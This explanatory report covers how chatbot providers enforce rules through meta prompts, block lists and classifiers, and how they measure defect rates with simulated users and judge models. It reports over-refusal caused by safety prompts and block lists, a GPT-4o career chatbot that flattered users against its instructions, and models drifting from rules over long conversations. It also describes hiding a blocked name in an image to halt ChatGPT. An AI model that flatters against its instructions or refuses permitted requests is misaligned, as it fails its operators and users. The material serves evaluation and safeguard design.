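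Kutomanov's own experiment removed such clashes. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no rule affected any other. Across 642,430 replacements, the model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. So even for a single model and rules this simple, the number of rules a prompt can safely contain depends on how often they apply.

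Mu and colleagues also found that adding a list of banned words to a meta prompt made their test cases much harder for models to pass. Ordinary software can match words exactly, so a provider has little reason to rely on the model alone to enforce such a list.

### Long conversations

Bing's chatbot behaved worse in long sessions, and later experiments have measured a similar decline in how well models follow rules.

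*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations. A simulated user stated rules taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and then asked everyday questions. A judge model, a language model that labels outputs by written guidelines, checked every reply. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the user stated one rule at the start, and by 38% when the user stated three. It fell by 63% when the user stated one rule at the start and added two more later, partly because the last replies had to obey three rules and the first only one. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule but ended below 60% accuracy with three.

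These rules came from the user, whereas many models have learned to prioritize a meta prompt. When a conversation became too long for a model's context window, the researchers also cut the oldest messages, which could remove the rule itself. A well-built product would keep the meta prompt and cut something else. The decline may therefore be smaller for a provider's rules, though not necessarily zero.

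Accuracy seems to decline partly because the rule gets further from the reply. When the simulated user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level and then declined again, faster than before. Kutomanov's review describes an earlier test with pictures, in which users added requirements over up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average. A provider's software can repeat its most important rules in the same way, though this makes the input longer. Guo and colleagues also found that this kind of safeguard helped less once a model had better training.

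The number of turns may matter more than the amount of text. Mu and colleagues put 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before a test question. When the examples were in separate turns, their fine-tuned Llama model strayed from its meta prompt more often as the number of examples increased. When all the examples were in one message, their number made little difference. Testing a model with one long message therefore doesn't show how well it follows its meta prompt in a long conversation.

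### Wording, order and rules about manner

McCauley and colleagues tested how much firmer wording helps by giving each model the same 99 conflicts under three versions of the rule. The plain version only stated the rule. The firm version also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. The scripted version added a set reply for the model to give when it refused.

| Compliance in a conflict | Plain rule | Firm rule | Firm rule with scripted refusal |
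|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of 32 configurations | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Adding a few more sentences, which a provider can do in minutes, brought the average model a larger gain than Guo and colleagues obtained by retraining GPT-5-Mini, although the two tests are not directly comparable. Weaker models got most of the benefit, since GPT 5.4 had little left to gain. The lower average for the scripted version is ambiguous because a model had to both obey the rule and give the set reply to pass, so one that obeyed but refused in its own words failed. A provider that cares only about the rule might accept such a refusal.

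Emphasis does not work on every model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that, compared with a plain meta prompt, one written in an authoritative style raised compliance by 27 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Geng and colleagues had more success by labelling the two requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and telling the model which to prefer. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's compliance from 14% to 76%. But a provider can't label a user's request before the user has written it, so the method is of little use in a live product.

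Rewording can also change results even when the meaning stays the same. Kutomanov's review describes a test by Dong and colleagues that gave models several close variants of each task and counted a success only if the model passed them all. GPT-5's score dropped the least, but it was still 18.3% lower than on the ordinary test. The largest drop was 61.8%. Scores should be lower on this test because a model has more chances to fail. But a developer who tests one phrasing of a question still can't assume that customers who phrase it differently will get an equally good answer.

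The advantage that Laddha and colleagues found for the earlier of two conflicting lines depends on both being in the same message. When the lines were in separate messages, the first one's share of wins fell from 72–95% to 23–63%, depending on the model. Moving a rule to the top of the meta prompt may therefore help it against the prompt's other lines, but does not protect it from what the user types later. In tasks that involved tools or files, a policy in the opening system or developer message won less often than the same text in an opening user message labeled as the operator's policy. This was true of all 14 models tested, with gaps of 6 to 49 percentage points, but the models all came from the Qwen and gpt-oss families, so the result may not carry over to others.

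Nearly all these experiments use rules that a program can check, such as a word count or a banned word. But many safety rules concern manner, such as being supportive without flattering people. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined how well a chatbot followed such rules in real use. They analysed all 17,930 turns from two studies in which 185 people discussed their career plans with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Two people labelled a sample of the turns, and language models whose labels agreed with theirs labelled the rest. The researchers then compared the chatbot's behaviour with its meta prompt.

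The chatbot kept its replies within the length limit, but it praised participants in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter. It also almost never challenged them, although it was instructed to do so gently. The two studies used different meta prompts, and the rules about manner failed under both. These results come from a single product, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a reader of any one friendly reply would not have noticed that it broke a rule. The flattery showed no link to how participants fared, but those the chatbot pressed most to make a decision reported the most doubt about their careers at the end. Nepal and colleagues advise designers to write rules that they can check against transcripts, and then to do so.

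### Over-refusal

A safety prompt can also make a model refuse too much. The best-known test for this is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. Its 450 requests include harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and unsafe ones for contrast. Röttger and colleagues found that safety prompts can make models refuse more requests of both kinds, and Zheng and colleagues found the same with Meta's safety prompt.

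Gupta and Tanwisuth used XSTest and other tests to compare meta prompts that told the model to refuse requests that might enable harm with meta prompts that told it to answer directly where possible. All 13 models refused more readily with the refusal prompts. The average criterion c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.30 with the refusal prompts and 0.55 with the answering prompts. For a model with a typical ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones (a d′ of 2.37), switching from an answering prompt to a refusal prompt would therefore raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

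The evidence on the newest models is limited, because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave each of them at most 30 requests. Even if all 30 had been harmless, a model that refuses 5% of harmless requests would have had about a one-in-five chance of answering them all. A sample this small is enough to detect a prompt that makes a model refuse everything, but not a rise in over-refusal from 2% to 5%.

McCauley and colleagues' results are more reassuring. Besides requests that conflicted with the restriction in the meta prompt, they ran 299 that were compatible with it, and the 32 configurations handled 96.6% of these correctly on average. The remaining 3.4% includes errors other than refusals, and without a run that left the restriction out, it is unclear how many of the errors the restriction caused. But narrow rules, such as a ban on naming competitors, evidently don't interfere with most permitted requests.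 General instructions to refuse anything that might be harmful leave the model more room to refuse permitted requests by mistake.

How much over-refusal a provider should accept depends on who uses its product. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages that sound dangerous, of which 1,000 are unsafe and 9,000 are harmless. At the rates implied by Gupta and Tanwisuth's results, the refusal prompt would stop about 75 more unsafe requests than the answering prompt, but it would also refuse about 250 more harmless ones. That may be a good trade if the unsafe requests could lead to serious injury, and a bad one if they would lead only to rude jokes. To choose, the provider needs to measure both error rates on its own chatbot, using a mix of messages like the one it receives.

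## How a block list works and where it errs

A word ban in a meta prompt, such as OpenAI's instruction to a model not to mention goblins, makes the word less likely but does not rule it out. A block list always treats the same text the same way, because the outcome depends only on the text and the list. But the software ignores what the text means, which causes most of a block list's errors.

### From text to match

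Microsoft's instructions for Azure AI Content Safety, a service that screens text for other software, include "bleed" as a sample block list entry and "I want to beat you till you bleed" as the test sentence. Suppose the pharmacy copies this entry after a customer threatens one of its staff in the chat.

The software first normalises the incoming text, usually by converting capitals to lower case and dropping punctuation. It then splits the text into words, which in English mostly means at the spaces. *Denied words*, a help page from the chatbot company ingenious.ai, gives the example of an entry "crypto", which matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography". Software that searched for an entry's letters anywhere in the text would find "sex" in "Essex". But when the software matches only whole words, "bleed" does not match "bleeding" or "bled", so the pharmacy has to add every form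 it wants to stop. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so the software needs another way to find where each word ends.

A program can store the block list in a lookup table, where checking for a word takes about as long with ten thousand entries as with ten. If the list also contains phrases of two or three words, the program looks up every pair and triple of neighbouring words too. A message of 100 words has 100 single words, 99 pairs and 98 triples, so it needs 297 lookups. A computer does this in far less time than a model needs to write a reply.

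An entry can also be a pattern, which programmers write as a "regular expression". The pattern *colou?r* matches both "color" and "colour", because the question mark makes the letter before it optional. Another pattern could match any 16-digit number, to stop customers from posting their card numbers in the chat. It would also match 16-digit parcel numbers, which a shop's customers have good reasons to type.

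Cloud services limit how long a list can be and what an entry can contain. For example, the word filter from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does not accept phrases of more than three words, according to *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*.

| Feature | Number of entries | Length of an entry | What it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, block lists for models on Azure | 10,000 per list | 1,000 characters | Exact text or a pattern |
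| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 across all lists | 128 characters | Words and phrases |
| AWS, word filter | 10,000 | Three words | Exact words and phrases |

In both Microsoft products, a new entry takes effect in about five minutes. AWS also offers a ready-made list of profanities, which it keeps updating. A provider that switches this list on doesn't have to compile its own, but AWS's updates can then change what the provider's chatbot accepts.

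### What happens after a match

The simplest response to a match is to refuse the prompt. On Azure, Microsoft's service returns an error instead of a reply when a prompt matches a block list entry. The error includes the name of the matching list, and the provider's software has to turn it into a readable message for the customer. If that message is only a general apology, a customer who asked about bleeding gums won't know which word triggered the block.

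AWS replaces the blocked text with a message the provider wrote in advance. The software in *Denied words* can discard the model's reply and start a scripted passage for that kind of content. The pharmacy could use such a passage to give the customer its phone number.

If the match is in the model's reply, Azure cuts the reply off at that point. It reports the request as successful and adds a note that a filter ended the reply. If a provider's software ignores this note, customers may see half a sentence with no explanation.

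Both AWS and ingenious.ai also let a provider record a match without blocking anything. The provider can have a person review the recorded messages, or test a new entry this way for a day to see what it would have blocked. In the pharmacy's case, most matches for "bleed" would probably come from people asking about gums, noses and blood thinners.

### Checking the message or the reply

If the software checks the customer's message, it can stop a request before the model runs. But a message without any listed words can still lead to a reply that contains one, perhaps because the word was in a retrieved document. Customers may also have good reasons to use a listed word, for example to report that someone called them a slur.

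A check on the reply covers the text that the provider publishes. It uses more computation because the model must generate the reply first. It also cannot distinguish a reply that uses a slur from one that explains why the word is offensive.

AWS lets the provider apply each entry to messages, replies or both, and suggests using the filter for competitors' names, among other things. If the headphone shop applied such an entry to messages, it would turn away a customer who named a rival when asking whether that rival's charger fits the shop's headphones. If the shop applied the entry only to replies, the chatbot could answer the question as long as the answer didn't name the rival.

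Checking replies is harder when the product streams them, meaning it shows them as the model generates them. Customers like streaming because they can start reading at once, but the software may not find a match until they have read the beginning of a blocked phrase, or all of it.

The safest solution is to give up streaming and check the model's whole reply before the user sees any of it, as a service from the security company F5 does. As a compromise, the software can hold back a small piece of the reply at a time, check it and then release it. This is the default on Amazon's service, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, and it adds a short delay to each piece. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, so a reply of 2,000 characters needs about 40 checks. A larger interval means fewer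 checks, but the text arrives in bigger blocks.

Cutting the reply into pieces can split a listed phrase between one piece and the next. In one of AWS's examples, with an interval of three characters, the word "Hello" arrives as "Hel" and "lo". A filter that examined each piece alone would miss it. To prevent this, the software has to keep the end of the text it has already checked. If the longest entry has L characters, keeping the last L − 1 is enough. But if the software has already released those characters to the customer, it can stop only the rest of the phrase.

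Providers can also show the text immediately and check it in the background. AWS warns that inappropriate text may then remain visible until the scan finishes, after which the service blocks the rest of the reply. AWS doesn't mask sensitive information in this mode, presumably because the customer may already have seen it. In Microsoft's version, the warning can come in steps of up to about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 English words, a delay that may be acceptable for a swear word but not for a customer's address.

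### Lists and classifiers

Block lists and classifiers make different mistakes. A list with the entry "bleed" treats the threat in Microsoft's test sentence the same way as the question "What can I do if my gums bleed?" A classifier can give the two different scores because it was trained on whole sentences. Azure's classifiers score hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence separately, and a provider can block severe cases and allow mild ones.

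Harmful messages can also consist entirely of ordinary words. In her interview with Microsoft Research, Hanna Wallach gave the example of a user who asks how to convince a sister that dating an Arab man is sinful. A list could stop this message only by blocking words that many other people use harmlessly. A list also misses altered spellings and paraphrases.

The entries in a block list are readable, so the provider can see which entry blocked a message and delete that entry. A classifier gives the provider a score but often no clear reason for it, and correcting one mistake can change the classifier's decisions about many other messages. The provider can also use a list to cover a gap in a classifier's training on the day someone notices it, for example by adding a slang word for self-harm in a regional language.

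Many products use both block lists and classifiers. Azure AI Content Safety has a setting that ends the check as soon as the text matches a list, before the classifiers run. This makes sense if the provider wants to block every message that contains a listed word. If the pharmacy turned the setting on, it would lose the scores that could separate threats from questions about gums. With the setting off, its software could let a message through when the list matched but the score for violence was low.

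### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are unwanted. The block list blocks 600 of the unwanted messages. It also blocks 0.5% of the other 999,000, which is 4,995 messages. In total, it blocks 5,595 messages, of which only 600, or about 11%, are unwanted.

A developer who tested the list on a few hundred acceptable messages might see only one or two mistakes and conclude that it was accurate. But because there are 999 acceptable messages for every unwanted one, even a small error rate on acceptable messages produces more wrong blocks than correct ones.

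In general, let q be the share of messages that are unwanted, r the share of those that the list catches, and f the share of acceptable messages that it also stops. The share of blocks that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

With q = 0.001, r = 0.6 and f = 0.005, this comes to 0.107. Changing one value at a time shows which matters most.

| Case | Right blocks per day | Wrong blocks per day | Precision |
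|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 600 | 4,995 | 11% |
| List catches every unwanted message | 1,000 | 4,995 | 17% |
| List stops 0.05% of acceptable messages instead of 0.5% | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| One message in ten is unwanted | 60,000 | 4,500 | 93% |

Adding entries until the list catches everything would hardly improve its precision, even if the new entries caused no wrong blocks. Reducing wrong blocks helps much more. The last row also shows why a provider should not rely on another company's experience with a list, because the same entries can work well on a forum full of abuse and badly in a pharmacy's chat.

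A few entries often cause most of the wrong blocks. Suppose "bleed" causes 3,000 of the 4,995 wrong blocks but only 20 of the 600 correct ones. If the provider deletes it, the list still blocks 580 unwanted messages and wrongly blocks 1,995 others, so its precision rises from about 11% to about 23%. To find such an entry, the provider has to record which entry caused each block and have someone read a sample of the blocked messages.

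Another option is to use the list only to select messages for a second check. If a person needs 30 seconds for each of the 5,595 messages, reviewing them all takes about 47 hours, or a full working day for six people. A classifier is cheaper. If it blocked 90% of the unwanted messages that the list selected and 5% of the acceptable ones, it would block 540 and 250 messages respectively, which would raise precision to 68%. It might not reach these rates in practice, because messages that contain a listed word are harder to recognise as acceptable than most.

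Whether a list is worth having depends on how harmful the messages are as well as on its precision. If the 600 messages could lead to a death, the provider may accept 4,995 wrong refusals, especially if each includes a phone number, but it probably shouldn't if the messages are merely rude.

### Whose text gets blocked

Even when a block list's overall error rate is only 0.5%, people whose work or identity involves a listed word run into errors constantly, while most others never do. If the errors were spread evenly, someone who sent 20 messages a day would run into one about every ten days.

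GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a list of 1,170 terms. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list kept Copilot from responding to text that contained these terms and from suggesting them itself. Besides offensive words, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". A programmer writing a menu of countries for an address form could therefore trigger the list.

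GitHub stored the terms on its block list as hashes. A program computes these codes from the words, and nobody can easily turn them back into words. The software checks text by hashing each word it receives and comparing the result with the list. Hashing hid the terms from casual readers, but an outsider could still discover them one at a time by hashing guesses and looking for matches.

Dolan-Gavitt called the block list "not a very sophisticated approach—really just a list of bad words". He thought that some entries served less to protect users than to spare the company embarrassment, which would explain the political terms. A code assistant has little reason to comment on Israel, so its maker loses little by blocking the word, while a single offensive suggestion could spread widely on social media. However, the block hindered programmers who needed the word.

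In a later discussion on GitHub's forum, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that the assistant stopped making suggestions for code containing "gender" or "sex". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories in the data. The person who opened the discussion said that Copilot stopped working in most of a project's files, and reported this as a bug because GitHub had not documented the behaviour. This probably happened because such assistants send the surrounding code to the model with each request, so a single column called "gender" can affect every suggestion nearby. These complaints don't show how many programmers had the problem.

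Researchers had found the same kind of unevenness in filtered training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied a large collection of web pages that Google researchers had assembled to train language models, leaving out every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also unusually likely to be removed. A block list on a finished product can err in the same direction, but the provider can correct it by deleting an entry.

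### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It produced an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same behaviour for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

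According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The model could therefore write them, and the obstacle was in the software around ChatGPT. 404 Media found that the chat ended when a user typed "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. That message did not contain the name as listed, so the software must have found it in the reply, as Ars Technica also concluded.

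The best-documented case involves Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed corporate misconduct. He threatened to sue OpenAI, and the dispute ended in April 2023 when the company agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, Ars Technica noticed that ChatGPT stopped at his name, so the filter also blocked true statements about him.

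The reasons for the other names are less certain. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He wrote about it in 2023, but told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data. Nobody found a comparable complaint from Zittrain or Faber. A lawsuit did not always lead to a block. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation, but Ars Technica found that his name worked normally.

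Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica did not know why OpenAI had blocked the names. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood settlement and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. The evidence supports his claim that a filter existed and makes the link to Hood plausible, but it supports Techdirt's objection that Ars Technica did not know why Zittrain's and Faber's names were blocked.

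OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of failures by AI systems. OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block. The other names stayed on the list at the time.

A name is a poor entry because it rarely belongs to only one person. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Other people can also misuse such an entry. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Someone could also add a listed name to a web page to keep ChatGPT from summarising it. In both cases, the user would see a failure with no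 visible cause.

At least one entry was still blocked in April 2025, two years after Jonathan Turley complained about the false accusation and more than four months after the press had written about the block. That month, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT who Turley was and repeatedly received the reply "I'm unable to produce a response". The group suspected political censorship, partly because ChatGPT readily answered questions about one of Turley's longtime opponents. Turley's complaint is a simpler explanation, and the list had also included people with no connection to American party politics.

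Wrong blocks can do more damage when no person is reading the chat. A customer of the pharmacy who gets a strange refusal can rephrase the question, but an automated system may pass missing or wrong data to the next program. In December 2025, a business customer complained on Microsoft's support forum that Azure's default filters sometimes blocked or altered phone numbers (Rehman, 2025, *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*). As a result, transcripts went missing from emails, and text messages went out with wrong or default values. It is unclear whether a pattern, a classifier or something else caused this.

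### Blocking a phrase when the picture is the problem

Microsoft's Copilot Designer generates pictures from written descriptions. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission about what he had seen while testing it. The technology site Stuff (2024) reported that phrases about abortion rights had produced pictures of demons and monsters. It reported that the tool had also produced pictures of teenagers with assault rifles and sexualised images of women in violent scenes.

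Within days, Microsoft blocked prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. When Stuff tried them, it received a message that something might have triggered Microsoft's guidelines on responsible AI. Microsoft told the broadcaster CNBC it was monitoring the tool and adding controls, according to GZERO Media, a news site about international affairs.

None of these phrases is offensive. The problem was what the image model drew in response to them, and blocking the phrases did not change the model. Someone who described an abortion debate in other words could presumably still get an image of a monster. The block also prevented students from making posters for either side of the debate. The Decoder (2024), a site that covers AI, reported that the tool still produced images of violent car crashes, as well as pictures of Disney characters that might infringe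 copyright.

The Decoder also described a new warning that users who broke the guidelines several times would lose access to the tool. This penalty makes wrong blocks more serious. If the software counts every match as a violation, a user can lose access by trying several versions of an innocent request. Providers with this rule should count only matches that a person or a second check has confirmed as violations.

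Still, the quick block made sense as a first response, because Microsoft could not correct the image model in a few days and the pictures were already in the press. A filter on the finished pictures would have fitted the problem better, because it could have blocked the monster picture and let the student's poster through. But it would have required a classifier that reliably recognises such images.

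### When a list is the right tool

Techdirt argued that blocking names may be the cheapest way for a company to avoid legal threats, but that it is neither sustainable nor sensible. This criticism is fair for a permanent list that grows with each complaint, but less convincing for the first hours of an emergency. If a chatbot starts giving out a private person's phone number, a block list can stop it within about five minutes. A new rule in the meta prompt might work nearly as fast, but some of the people who asked would probably still get the number. Blocking the number also interferes with almost nothing else, because a phone number has hardly any other use in a conversation.

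A legal order can also require more certainty than a meta prompt offers, and China requires providers to maintain a library of keywords. How well a list fits an order depends on what the order forbids. If a court prohibits naming a child in a criminal case, an entry with the child's full name matches the prohibition closely, although it also affects other people with that name. A list is less precise when the order concerns a false statement. In Hood's case, OpenAI could have tried a pattern that matched only replies containing both his name and "bribery". But that pattern might also have blocked a true account of what he exposed, and missed a false one that used "corruption" instead.

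Some slurs have so few acceptable uses that nearly every match is correct, at least in a shop chatbot's replies. The same entry would produce more wrong matches in customers' messages, where people may quote an insult to report it, and still more in a tool for historians or content moderators. For words with several meanings, such as "bleed", a classifier or a person should make the final decision.

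Each entry also needs an owner and a date for deciding whether to keep it. A block added during an emergency produces few complaints afterward, since most users never type the word and those who do often can't tell what stopped them. The provider can check an old entry by setting it to record matches for a few days without blocking them, then reading the matches.

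## How providers measure the rate of bad outputs

A log of block list matches covers only text that contained a listed word. If the pharmacy's chatbot politely tells a parent how much ibuprofen to give, no entry matches, and the pharmacy may never find out. To learn how often this happens, someone has to collect many replies and compare each one with a written rule. No customer conversations exist before a release, and afterward the harmful ones may be too rare to appear in a random sample. For Bing Chat, Microsoft therefore generated test conversations in bulk and had a language model label them.

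### From a written definition to a defect rate

Hanna Wallach told Microsoft Research that the measurement work had three steps: define the harms and write inputs, use the inputs to generate outputs, and evaluate the outputs. She compared it to giving an AI system a survey. Her team had already spent eight months on a framework for measuring unfair treatment of social groups, and extended it to whole conversations and other kinds of harmful content. A Microsoft group that included Wallach described the technical side in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023).

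Experts on the harm first write guidelines that define it, give examples and specify which outputs count as defects in this product. What counts as a defect is a policy decision. In Wallach's example, a company may let its chatbot describe stereotypes in general but not claim to have experienced them. The pharmacy's guidelines would have to settle the cases that its rule left open, such as "Is 200 mg too much?"

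The experts also write templates, which are instructions for a simulated user with blanks for details such as a name or a topic. One of Magooda and colleagues' examples concerns web search. With the name "John", the chatbot name "ZBot" and the topic "champions league schedule" filled in, it amounts to this:

> Play the part of John, who is searching the web with ZBot. Tell ZBot that you have read about the Champions League schedule. Over the next few turns, ask for more information about it.

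Other topics for the same template include a 2007 Chevrolet pickup and Hindi films. Ten templates with 50 topics each would produce 500 different conversations. To test for a harm, the experts fill the blanks with details likely to elicit it. Wallach's team took these details from classifications of harm in linguistics and the social sciences, so it could check whether the test covered each type of harm. The pharmacy might use blanks for a medicine, a patient's age and a reason the customer can't wait for a pharmacist.

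A language model then follows each completed template and converses with the system under test. That system only needs to accept and return text, so the same conversations can test a model on its own or a finished chatbot with its meta prompt and filters.

Finally, a judge model reads each conversation alongside the guidelines and returns a score and a written reason. Magooda and colleagues give the example of a ten-point scale for violent content on which a score of 7 or more is a defect. The software counts the defects and computes

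defect rate = outputs that meet the definition of a defect / all outputs in the test

If the threshold is 7 and 60 of 1,000 conversations score 7 or more, the defect rate is 6%. Raising the threshold to 8 would probably lower the rate even if the product stayed the same. The rate also depends on whether scores equal to the threshold count as defects, which could make a large difference on a ten-point scale. Magooda and colleagues' printed formula excludes those scores, but their example includes them.

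### Microsoft's results from 2023

For Bing Chat, Wallach's team wrote guidelines for human experts and then converted them for GPT-4. She said it took many revisions before GPT-4 agreed with the experts well enough. Magooda and colleagues published figures on how closely GPT-4 agreed with people about one quality, groundedness, meaning that an answer contains only information from the documents supplied with the question. People and GPT-4 separately scored 266 answers from 1 (contradicts the documents) to 5 (follows from them).

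GPT-4's scores and the human scores were identical for 60% of the answers and within one point for 80.5%. They were within two points for 93.6%, but that figure means little because a judge that gave every answer a 3 would always be within two points. The guidelines used 2, 3 and 4 for cases that the documents could not settle, without distinguishing between them, so some of the disagreement may reflect the scale and not GPT-4's reading of the answers. Magooda and colleagues called the results preliminary and noted that they still had to measure how often people agreed with one another.

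They also used the method to compare three models, whose names they withheld. GPT-4 was both the simulated user and the judge.

| Defect rate, 2023 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Song lyrics | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Text from books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Text from news articles | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The templates steered the simulated user towards the harm, so the top row does not measure how often these models produce hateful content in ordinary conversations. The differences in that row are also small. Each model would need about 3,200 independent conversations before chance stopped being a plausible explanation for the gap between 14.9% and 13.2%. For the gap in song lyrics, a few dozen would be enough.

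Models 2 and 3 leaked protected text at identical rates for songs, books and news. Magooda and colleagues suggested that the measurement set might need more or better tests to distinguish the two models. They concluded that both leaked less than Model 1, which is true of songs and news but not of books. A single average over all three categories would not have shown the exception for books.

### Simulated users and judges in 2026

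The method has spread since 2023, though the models of that year are out of date. In September 2024, Microsoft was offering it to customers as Azure AI Studio safety evaluations. The tool simulated a user trying to elicit a certain kind of content and then rated the replies, according to Ray's article for Microsoft's news site, *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*. Groups of experts regularly audited the ratings. Researchers now routinely use simulated users and judges, as in Canaverde and colleagues' 50-turn conversations.

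Anthropic tests its Claude models in simulated conversations that imitate, step by step, how someone might use them to manipulate public opinion. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time.

The judge's accuracy depends mainly on what it has to judge. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used software and a small OpenAI model to grade answers to test questions, most of which had a known correct answer. People reviewed 1,280 of the grades and agreed with 98.7%. But they concentrated on answers graded as wrong, so the figure is weak evidence of how many wrong answers were graded as correct.

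The manner of a reply is harder to grade. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which the open model Kimi K2 played the user. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight behaviours, including flattery, pushback and referral to outside help. The research assistants' grades had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. GPT-5's grades matched each assistant's more closely than the two assistants' grades matched each other.

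This is good news about the judge, though less impressive than it sounds. If each grader's scores consist of the true intensity of a behaviour plus independent random errors, the correlation between two graders is the product of their correlations with the truth. Two equally accurate people whose scores have a correlation of 0.41 would therefore each have a correlation of about 0.64 with the truth. A judge only has to do better than 0.64 to agree with both people more than they agree with each other. The calculation assumes that the graders don't share mistakes. If all three mistook flattery for kindness, their scores could agree even though they were wrong.

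However, Kirgis and colleagues reached the same main conclusions whether they used the human grades or GPT-5's. A judge that is unreliable on single replies can still give a useful average over hundreds of them, as long as its errors don't lean in one direction.

Magooda and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, sometimes gave the same conversation different labels on different runs, so they ran it several times, for example five or seven, and took the most common label. If a judge makes a random error in 10% of its labels, the majority of five independent runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. But an error caused by misinterpreting the guidelines will probably recur in all five runs. Magooda and colleagues also saw GPT-4 justify a label by citing passages that the conversation did not contain. Reading a sample of the written reasons is an easy way to catch this.

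### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a provider knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the defect rate. It needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real defects that the judge labels as defects, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it labels as acceptable. The rate that the judge reports combines the defects it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

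Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the pharmacy's judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 60 of 1,000 conversations as defective, or 6.0%. The corrected rate is 0.04 / 0.83, or 4.8%, which means about 48 conversations contain a real defect. The judge catches 41 of them, misses seven, and wrongly flags 19 of the 952 acceptable conversations.

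The result depends heavily on the specificity, because most of the conversations are acceptable.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate when the judge reports 6.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 5.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 4.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 3.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 6.0% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the estimated rate more than an error of ten points in the sensitivity. Chance adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 conversations, the 95% margin of error around the reported 6.0% is about 1.5 points either way, and the correction widens it to about 1.8 points. The true rate could therefore be from 3.0% to 6.6%, even if the provider knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

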